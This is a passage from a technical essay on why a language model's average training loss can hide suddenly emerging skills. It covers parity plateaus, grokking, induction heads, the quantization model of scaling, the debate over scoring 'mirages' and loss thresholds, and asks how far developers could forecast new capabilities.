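The average push on the weight at a hidden position equals the product of the corresponding weights in the other k − 1 blocks. The average push on every other weight is zero. If the relevant weights all start at 1, they stay equal to each other, and their common value w obeys

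dw/dt = w^(k−1)

The larger w is, the faster it grows. For k of at least 3, integrating from w = 1 gives the time needed to reach a given value:

t = (1 − 1/w^(k−2)) / (k − 2)

As w grows without limit, t approaches 1/(k − 2), so the weights reach infinity in a finite time. When the weight has grown to w, a fraction 1 − 1/w^(k−2) of that time has passed.

Now take k = 4 and blocks of 100 inputs. The 99 irrelevant weights in a block stay at +1 or −1, and their contributions add up to a random number with a typical size of √99, or about 10. The hidden bit has little influence on the sign of the block's sum until w is about that large. Reaching 10 takes 1 − 1/100, or 99%, of the time. If q is the chance that the random number is smaller in size than w, the accuracy is ½ + ½q⁴:

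| Weight on the hidden positions | Share of the time gone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% |
| 10 | 99% | 61% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 92% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

After 96% of the time, the relevant weights have grown fivefold, but accuracy has risen by only one percentage point, which a 1,000-question test would probably miss. With k = 6, the weights take 99.99% of the time to reach 10. In general, the network's error is provably above 49% for all but a fraction of order m^(1−k/2) of the time, where m is the number of inputs per block.

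Although the researchers call this a loss plateau, the theorem concerns the share of wrong answers. The average loss in their proof is −wᵏ, which for k = 4 falls from −1 to −625 by the time accuracy reaches 51%. The loss on a single example typically varies by more than 10,000 in either direction, so an observer would need a couple of thousand examples to notice this drop. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and starting weights whose product is positive, which happens half the time. It shows how steady growth can produce a jump, but it does not predict how long the plateau will last in an ordinary network.

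### Progress measures

If the weights are moving towards the solution, some number computed from them should track that movement. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the state of training that helps predict how long the network still needs. The definition is loose enough that even a program that tries every possible set in a fixed order has a progress measure, the number of sets it has tried. Only a search with no memory, whose remaining time never depends on what has happened so far, has no progress measure.

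Their own measure is the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose gradually while the loss and accuracy were flat, and it behaved clearly differently when they trained the network on pure noise. The improvement showed in the loss only once the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones.

### Grokking and modular addition

Later work applied the same idea to a network whose solution was much less obvious. In grokking, which Power and colleagues first described in 2022, a network gets all its training examples right early but learns to handle new ones only much later. Barak and colleagues saw grokking with parity when they trained a network repeatedly on a small fixed set of strings.

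Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes over the training data.

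By taking the finished network apart, they found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a as the angle 2πka/113, by means of a sine and a cosine. The middle layers combine these for the two inputs with the school formula

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

and its counterpart for the sine, which gives the angle of the sum. For each possible answer c, the network then computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This is largest when c is the right answer.

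With only one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so a small error could change the network's answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

The researchers confirmed this account by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. When they erased the directions in the middle layer that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

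The same deletions gave them two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method gets better. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed. It rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers and starts using the rotation method for the training pairs too. Applied to earlier points in the same run, the two measures divide training into three phases:

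| Phase | Passes over the data | Ordinary loss | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling, excluded loss levels off |

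So the rotation method formed over about 8,000 passes without showing up in either ordinary loss. Test accuracy jumped even later, when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had presumably been interfering with the rotation method on new pairs. Weight decay could remove them because the rotation method solves the task with smaller weights.

Two of the conditions limit what grokking implies for language models. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on this task without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, the delay between memorising and generalising also disappeared, and training and test loss fell together, though still sharply and only after some time. Language models see most of their training text about once, so they have less opportunity for a long delay of this kind. The parity experiments are the closer analogy in this respect because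 they also used fresh examples.

### How much the observer has to know

Nanda and colleagues could compute both measures only because they had already read the five frequencies off the finished network. Halfway through the run, an observer would have seen a flat test loss and not known which frequencies to look for. The researchers also tracked how strongly the weights concentrate on any small set of frequencies, which requires only the guess that frequencies matter. But this number rose sharply during cleanup, together with the test accuracy, so it would have given little warning.

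The measure for parity requires less knowledge, because the largest weight change can be computed without knowing the hidden positions. But Barak and colleagues chose it because their analysis had shown that the solution would appear as a few fast-growing weights. In a language model, billions of weights change for many reasons at once, so a large change in some of them would not show which skill was forming.

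Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, that finding them took much manual work, and that they could not predict when the jump would come. These limitations were still typical in November 2026. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nearly all forecasts made from a network's internals are also retrospective.

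Other experiments have strengthened the case that the hidden changes cause the jump. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17, with fresh examples at every step. A transformer uses attention to select which earlier tokens to draw on. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely moved, but the share of attention on the correct numbers rose noticeably. The plateau became shorter when the researchers boosted this attention and longer when they weakened it. Starting the network with trained attention weights largely removed the plateau, while starting it with other trained parts did not. Here too, measuring progress requires knowing which numbers the network should attend to.

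A more general method is to test whether the network's features already contain the answer, even if its output does not use them properly. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this for addition modulo 31 in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. At various points in training, they fitted a new output layer to the network's features using only the training pairs, then tested it on the remaining pairs. In all 20 runs, the new output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network did. Researchers can run this test without understanding the network's algorithm, but they need labelled examples of the skill, as they do to measure the task loss.

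In the same runs, the network's own accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90% over 7,500 steps while the training loss varied by less than 8%. This is a loose definition of flat, because for a language model with a loss of about 2 nats, 8% is 0.16 nats, around three times the gain from tenfold compute in the earlier example. The training method is also unusual. Apart from weight decay, each step has a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss has almost stopped changing.

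Two other papers describe similar separations between loss and feature learning. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), networks trained with steps of this kind kept improving their features for thousands of steps while the loss stayed at a floor set by the step size. Freezing the later layers let the researchers control when the loss fell separately from when the network learned the features. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) recommends separately tracking the loss, the input directions the network responds to, and a refitted output layer, because a network can learn useful features before it uses them well.

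### Evidence from language models

The evidence for this in language models is weaker. Barez and colleagues point out that grokking experiments differ from pretraining in the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the experiments' quantitative conclusions apply to pretraining. Gopalani and Hu did find two features of their plateaus early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo. The models repeated themselves, and their internal states for different tokens were nearly parallel. These signs are easy to measure without knowing any solution, but they indicate that a model is early in training and can't be used to tell which skill is forming.

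Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure what changes inside a network while the loss is flat, in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of OLMoE sends a token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. For training texts on which the loss had already settled at a low level, they recorded the sequence of experts the model used for each text and counted the changes needed to turn one text's sequence into another's.

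On these texts, the routes became more alike as training continued, while the model's scores on tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry rose. The correlation between route distance and test accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four areas. The correlation between training loss and test accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.79, although a loss that predicted accuracy well would have a strongly negative correlation with it. Unlike restricted loss, route distance can be calculated without knowing how the model solves the tasks.

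This suggests that a large model keeps reorganising itself after its loss on particular texts has levelled off, but it is much weaker evidence of the kind of hidden progress seen in the parity experiments. Li and colleagues selected texts whose loss stayed close to its final value, so the flat loss is partly a result of the selection. They also had at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that both change steadily over so few checkpoints will be strongly correlated. The most important limitation for a developer who wants a warning is that they calculated the correlations only from the point at which accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so the correlations cannot show whether the routes changed before the skills appeared.

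## How an average loss hides sudden gains in single skills

In the parity experiments, the loss on the skill stayed flat while the solution formed. The second view is that the loss on a skill drops, often sharply, but the drop is hidden only because the loss is averaged over all the other tokens too.

### One token in ten million

If a skill affects a fraction f of all tokens, and learning it lowers the loss on each of them by Δ nats, the average loss falls by f × Δ. For example, suppose a skill affects one token in ten million and learning it lowers the loss there by 3 nats, which makes the right token about 20 times as likely. The average loss then falls by 0.0000003 nats.

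The final losses of two runs of the same training recipe differ by far more than the drop caused by learning the skill. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens with five different seeds. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, about 9,000 times the drop from the skill. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports up to 0.006 nats for a model with 125 million parameters, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports about 0.008 for one with 300 million parameters and little training data. These models are all small, and the spread may well be narrower in large ones. But even if it were a hundred times smaller, it would still be about 90 times the drop from the skill.

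Differences between seeds matter when comparing a run with a forecast or with another run. They don't arise within a single run, but there the aggregate loss is falling even without the new skill. In the earlier example, using ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 0.05 nats. At that rate, learning the skill lowers the loss by the same amount as a 0.001% increase in compute.

The same drop is obvious to anyone who knows which tokens to check. Ajroldi and colleagues measured the loss on about 838 million held-out tokens. About 84 of those tokens would need the skill, and the average loss on these 84 would fall by 3 nats. A skill that saves 3 nats on each token that needs it would have to be needed for about one token in 560 to move the aggregate loss by two standard deviations. Few of the skills that worry safety researchers are likely to be that common in ordinary text, and how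 common a skill is in text is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

### A skill common enough to show

Continuing a repeated pattern is one skill whose sudden gain is visible in the average loss. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, "Dursley" is a good guess. Transformers make this guess using two attention heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called an induction head, finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token and copies that earlier token.

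*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. To measure how well a model used its context, the researchers compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats over the same period and stayed there. The average loss fell faster for a while and then more slowly again, leaving a small bump in the curve.

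One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in this way, had no such bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models learned to use their context too. Removing the induction heads from small models also took away much of this ability. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints and removed no heads.

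The bump is visible because text repeats itself constantly, so the gain applies to a large share of tokens. Olsson and colleagues remark that many behaviours of interest, such as arithmetic, "would be microscopic on the loss curve". Even for this bump, some predictions got worse and offset part of the gain. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" on a later mention, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because it now predicted "Mrs Dursley" again.

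The same kind of circuit causes a much larger drop in the average loss when every training example requires it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers had to find the right label for an item from examples in the context. They first learned to pick at random between the two available labels. Then the loss fell suddenly to almost zero as the induction heads formed.

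A bump like this gives a developer little warning, since it appears while the skill is forming. It also doesn't show which skill caused it. Olsson and colleagues had to examine individual attention heads and tokens to find out.

### Many sudden drops in one smooth curve

If each new skill lowers the aggregate loss by a tiny step, a long series of such steps could look like the smooth scaling law that developers observe. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out when this would happen. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. It learns the most useful ones first, and their frequencies follow a power law. The kth most common skill matters for a share of tokens

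p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one skill. Its loss is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has the average loss

L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, an integral approximates the sum. The integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

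L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

The loss above the floor a therefore falls as a power law in the number of skills learned, with exponent α, even though the model learns each skill suddenly.

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). If each skill instead requires a fixed number of examples, a training set of D examples is enough to learn every skill for which D·p_k exceeds that number. In that case, n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

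The formula also shows that later skills are harder to see in the loss. Learning the nth skill lowers the loss by (b − a)p_n, which is a fraction α/n of the loss remaining above the floor. For α = 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured on the Pythia language models, the hundredth skill removes about 0.08% of that remaining loss and the ten-thousandth less than 0.001%. A skill that matters for one token in ten million would be roughly the 280,000th to be learned.

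Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on multitask sparse parity, a dataset they built to satisfy it. The data mix 500 parity puzzles, each with its own three hidden positions among 100 bits, and extra bits identify the puzzle. The puzzles' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each puzzle stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the average over all the puzzles fell smoothly, roughly as the formula predicts.

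This experiment shows that the average loss can fall smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly. It is less clear whether language models work this way. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for tokens that depend on a single skill. On most tokens, it fell gradually over several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many skills, but we would also expect gradual improvement if there were no discrete skills at all. Some of the sharp drops might be noise, because the researchers had only one training run for each model size.

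"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also describes an attempt to count the skills directly. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. When the groups were ranked by size, their size fell between ranks 100 and 1,000 with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, which is compatible with the measurement because its uncertainty is at least 0.2. But the measurement is also compatible with −1.35, the exponent implied by the Hoffmann formula, which separates out an irreducible loss and has α = 0.35.

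*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Real losses fall faster during training than they would if a network learned each skill independently, in order of frequency.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. One advantage is that developers wouldn't need examples of small models succeeding. However, they would have to know which tokens need the skill and assume that equally common skills are equally hard to learn.

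### A version with exact solutions

The quantization model treats each skill as either learned or not learned, and doesn't describe how it is learned during training. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives an equation for this process on the same multitask parity data. Its simplified model starts with a correct solution to each puzzle and learns only how strongly to use it. The strength R_k of skill k is the product of two weights, one from each layer of a small network. It starts near 0, and the skill is complete when it reaches 1. The loss on that skill is ½(1 − R_k)², and the total loss is the average of these losses weighted by the frequencies p_k.

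Because the strength is a product, each weight grows in proportion to the other. If the two are equal, training obeys

dR_k/dt = 2η p_k R_k (1 − R_k)

where η is the step size. Growth is slow when R_k is small, fastest at one half, and slow again near 1. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

R_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) e^(−2η p_k t))

where r is the starting strength. Frequency appears only in the product p_k·t, so a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly.

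The total loss is smooth because many skills improve at the same time. With r = 0.001, α = 0.6 and a long list of skills, each skill rises from 5% to 95% between 0.57 and 1.43 times the time it takes to reach 50%. When the hundredth skill is at 50%, those from about the 80th to the 142nd are between 5% and 95%. The total loss at that point combines about 60 partly finished rises, so no single one stands out.

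Rare skills rise more slowly than common ones, so their task loss gives a longer warning, counted in training steps. When a skill's strength reaches 5%, its task loss has already fallen by about 10%, and reaching one half will take about three quarters as long as the training so far. This holds only if someone measures the task loss and the network learns as the equation describes.

Ordinary networks have to discover the solutions first. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by fitting one constant, which slows learning by a factor of 22, to a two-layer network trained on a single puzzle. With the same constant, the equation predicted approximately when a network trained on five puzzles would begin to learn each one. In a small transformer, the time before the kth skill began to improve was also proportional to k^(α+1), as predicted. With α = 0.9, the fifth skill should take about 21 times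 as long to begin improving as the first.

The real network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because its neurons improved at different speeds. It also needed more examples of rare skills than the equation implies. Nam and colleagues think the network may treat a few examples of a rare puzzle as noise in the common ones. The forecast's test was also easy in one respect, because all five puzzles had the same number of bits and hidden positions and differed only in frequency. The equation doesn't cover skills that build on each other or compete.

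### Splitting the loss by direction

In these puzzles, the researchers knew which examples belonged to which skill. Ordinary text has no such labels, and predicting a single token may require several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method for finding sudden gains without knowing the skills in advance.

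One training step moves all the weights at once. POLCA splits this movement into separate directions in the space of weights and calculates how much each contributed to the change in loss on each example. For an example x and a direction d, the contribution is approximately

(slope of the loss on x along d) × (distance the weights moved along d)

plus a correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 nats per unit and the weights moved by 0.01 units, that direction lowered the loss on the example by about 0.02 nats. Adding up the contributions over training gives a separate loss curve for every example in every direction.

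To choose the directions, the researchers go through the checkpoints and, at each one, add the direction of greatest curvature in the loss that they have not yet included. They drop directions along which the average loss rose over the whole run. For each remaining direction, a clustering program groups examples whose loss curves have similar shapes. The researchers assume these examples gained from the same skill at the same time.

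Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated units, tens and so on, but not the digits that need a carry from those that don't. In the purest group, only 51% of the digits needed a carry. POLCA found a group in which 97% needed one, and that group contained 74% of the relevant carries. POLCA had an advantage here because it could search 50 directions for its best group. A method that splits the loss by individual weights, which also had 50 chances, reached 79%.

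The researchers also looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened. About 35% of POLCA's groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. This number is harder to interpret because the researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a moment, even a smooth one. The result also depends on which directions POLCA uses. With random directions, it still found a group in which 90% of the digits needed a carry, but only 3% of its groups had a late breakthrough.

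For English, they trained a transformer with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and examined 30 directions. The average loss fell along 26 of them, and 22 of those had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Along the same direction, the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way.

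In these English groups, the curve along one direction changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. This differs from the dilution arithmetic, where the task loss itself drops. If the loss on these tokens improves smoothly, the model's predictions on them are improving gradually, even if one component of the change is sudden. POLCA's English results are therefore better evidence that learning has hidden structure than that capabilities appear suddenly.

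POLCA works retrospectively, which limits its use as a warning system. It uses curves from the whole run to select directions and group examples, and a person then has to work out what each group has in common. It also needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it only on small models. It can still miss rare skills. Their English analysis covered 12,600 tokens, so a skill that matters for one token in ten million would almost certainly not appear in it.

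### Opposite movements within one test

Measuring each skill separately avoids dilution by unrelated text, but the score for a single skill is still an average over the test's questions. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) found that performance on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions, leaving the average almost unchanged.

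Wu and Lo compared 56 language models on six multiple-choice tests where abilities seem to emerge suddenly. They scored each model on each question as −(1 − p)², where p is the right answer's share of the probability the model assigned to the available options. Unlike accuracy, this score reflects small changes in probability. They then sorted the questions by how well the models below the point of sudden improvement scored on them.

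As training compute increased, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, then rose again, while scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose. Over much of the range before the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed roughly flat. It began to rise quickly at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started rising for the second time. On two of the three tests that Wu and Lo examined most closely, the jump remained even with a finer score based on probabilities instead of accuracy.

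One hard question shows how a model can get worse before it gets better. It asks which way heat "doesn't flow", according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of only 18%, the lowest of any option. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A model that learns some physics before it learns to handle negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses.

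Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast the jump in accuracy. Using only models below the point where accuracy jumps, they fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, then averaged the two and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam questions, this method predicted the rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to the accuracies did not.

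Wu and Lo made their forecasts with some hindsight. They located the jump by eye, using results that included the larger models, and chose types of curve that suited the patterns they had seen. A developer who has only the smaller models would not know whether a jump was near. Some of the later recovery on hard questions may also be regression to the mean, because Wu and Lo used the smaller models' scores to decide which questions were hard. They caution that some emergent abilities may not follow this pattern. For tasks without answer options, such as writing a program, a developer would first need a score that measures partial progress.

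## The case that loss does predict skills

People who think that loss is a good guide to skills make two claims. One is that apparent jumps often come from the way researchers mark answers. Some of the jumps that Wu and Lo studied remained under a finer score, but many did not. The other claim is that models trained on the same data have the same skills whenever they have the same loss. There is good evidence for both claims, but even if both are true, a developer may get less warning than they might hope.

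### How marking can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, set out the argument about marking. Suppose that the right answer is L tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability

p^L = e^(−L × loss)

where the loss is −ln p, the loss on each token. For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

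| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

A developer who counted wrong tokens would see steady improvement, but if they counted only perfect answers, the score would start near zero and then rise sharply. More than half of that rise would come after the model got 95% of tokens right. When the model gets 70% of tokens right, fewer than one answer in 1,000 is perfect, so a test with a few hundred questions would probably give a score of zero.

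Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the curves from this formula look much like published examples of emergence. They add that a jump looks sharper if the test has too few questions to detect small models' rare successes, or if researchers have tested too few large models to show the shape of the curve.

The researchers first tested the argument on arithmetic, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump with model size. The jump disappeared when the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. They also generated more questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often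 than chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer. However, results from only four models can look smooth even if the curve between them isn't.

They next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible emergence. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two methods. One gives a mark only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model's top choice is the right option. This percentage would mean less if most tasks used those two methods anyway. LaMDA's results are stronger evidence that the scoring methods caused the jumps, because its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities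 and the truth. BIG-Bench also has tens of thousands of combinations of task, scoring method and model family, so a few would probably look like jumps by chance.

Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergence. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the images with an error below a cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but abruptly when every image in a sequence had to be right. These experiments show that the scoring method can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

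In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more cautious, saying that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and explicitly leaving open whether others are real. The argument also depends on the loss on each token falling smoothly. In the sparse parity experiments, the task loss stayed flat, so scoring the outputs more finely would not have revealed gradual progress.

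### When all-or-nothing is the right score

Boaz Barak, one of the researchers behind those parity experiments, took a middle position in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, so progress looks sudden unless you measure the height of the jump. But Barak doesn't conclude that all emergence is a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require many steps in a row to go right, and one mistake can ruin everything after it. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score measures what people care about. For example, an attacker can't use a program for breaking into a computer if it fails at the last step, even if only a few tokens are wrong.

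In principle, someone who knew the steps of a task could measure the success rate on each one and multiply the rates. Barak objects that people often can't break a task into steps before they have solved it. So even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we might not be able to predict which new tasks a model with ten times the compute will solve.

The multiplication also magnifies errors. If a forecast of the loss per token is wrong by δ nats, the forecast chance of a perfect L-token answer is wrong by a factor of e^(Lδ). An error of 0.02 nats changes that chance by a factor of 1.5 for a 20-token answer and 55 for a 200-token answer. Long tasks, which are the most likely to show a sudden jump, therefore need the most precise forecasts.

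### The same loss, the same skill

If marking distorts the results, comparing models by their loss instead of their size may help. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and gave it 12 tests. When they plotted the scores against the loss, the points from all three models fell on a single curve for each test. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal.

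They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with its own size and number of tokens, and the results largely fell on the same curves. Most of the results for Meta's LLaMA models, which Du and colleagues read off published plots, did too. But the largest LLaMA model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss during the first tenth of its training. They suspect that smoothing in the original plots caused this, but they could not check.

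On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. Because they form two closely related pairs, their shared threshold is less striking than it would be for four unrelated tests.

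These thresholds are also a problem for the argument about marking. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option. The score still stayed flat until about 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only from a very poor starting point. A model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

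where lower is better. Above the threshold, the models did no better than this. A model that guesses confidently at random scores worse than 0.75, so it can improve merely by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Some of the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA could have the same explanation, especially as Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave less extreme probabilities. On the mathematics problems, on the other hand, Du and colleagues counted only exact answers, so marking may well explain part of that threshold.

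The strongest evidence that loss tracks skills is therefore also evidence that some jumps are real, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast them. All 28 of the smaller models stayed close to guessing on the four tests, so a developer who had trained only those would have seen no sign that scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, and they say that extrapolating from the higher-loss models cannot predict it.

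Once one model has crossed a loss threshold, developers can use that threshold for later models trained on the same data, though its usefulness depends on how precisely they know it. With the refitted Hoffmann constants from the earlier example, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.15 multiplies the compute needed by about two, while lowering it from 2.0 to 1.95 multiplies it by about six. Those constants were fitted to a different body of text, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the lower the threshold, the harder it is to estimate the compute needed to reach it.

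### A toy version of the threshold

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, looked for the same pattern in a much simpler setting. They trained small transformers on sequences of five-number vectors, where each sequence had its own hidden rule. Pieces of several sequences alternated, and a label at the start of each piece showed which sequence it came from. When a label came up again, the model had to recall the matching sequence and continue it.

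The models first learned to predict the second vector after a repeated label. They could do this without the label, because the first vector was enough to identify the sequence. Predicting the first vector required the label, and the models learned to do this later and much more abruptly. The researchers trained models of four sizes. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn recall, but all four began to improve at about the same loss on new data, a squared error of 0.065. For the second vector, the common threshold was slightly above 0.1. The smallest model was a partial exception in another comparison, where it learned recall at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a sizeable difference relative to these thresholds.

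The result makes it less likely that the pattern Du and colleagues found is specific to their models or tests. It also shows that two parts of what looks like one task can have different thresholds.

In another experiment, they asked checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to translate from English to Spanish after seeing two examples. When the examples had the meaningless labels X and Y, the model was poor at producing the first token of the translation until around step 50,000, when it improved sharply. When the labels were "English" and "Spanish", it did much better, and the first token was no longer harder than the second. The checkpoints, and so their pretraining losses, were the same in both cases. A loss threshold for a skill therefore applies to one prompt, and a better prompt may reveal the skill at a higher loss.

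### Why a rare skill can still have a threshold

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues offers an explanation for how a skill could arrive at a definite loss even when learning it barely changes the loss. If every model learns skills in order from most to least common, then all models with the same loss have learned the same first n skills. They will also learn the next skill at the same loss, even if learning it lowers the loss by less than a millionth of a nat. The loss then shows how far training has progressed, although almost all of its change comes from other skills.

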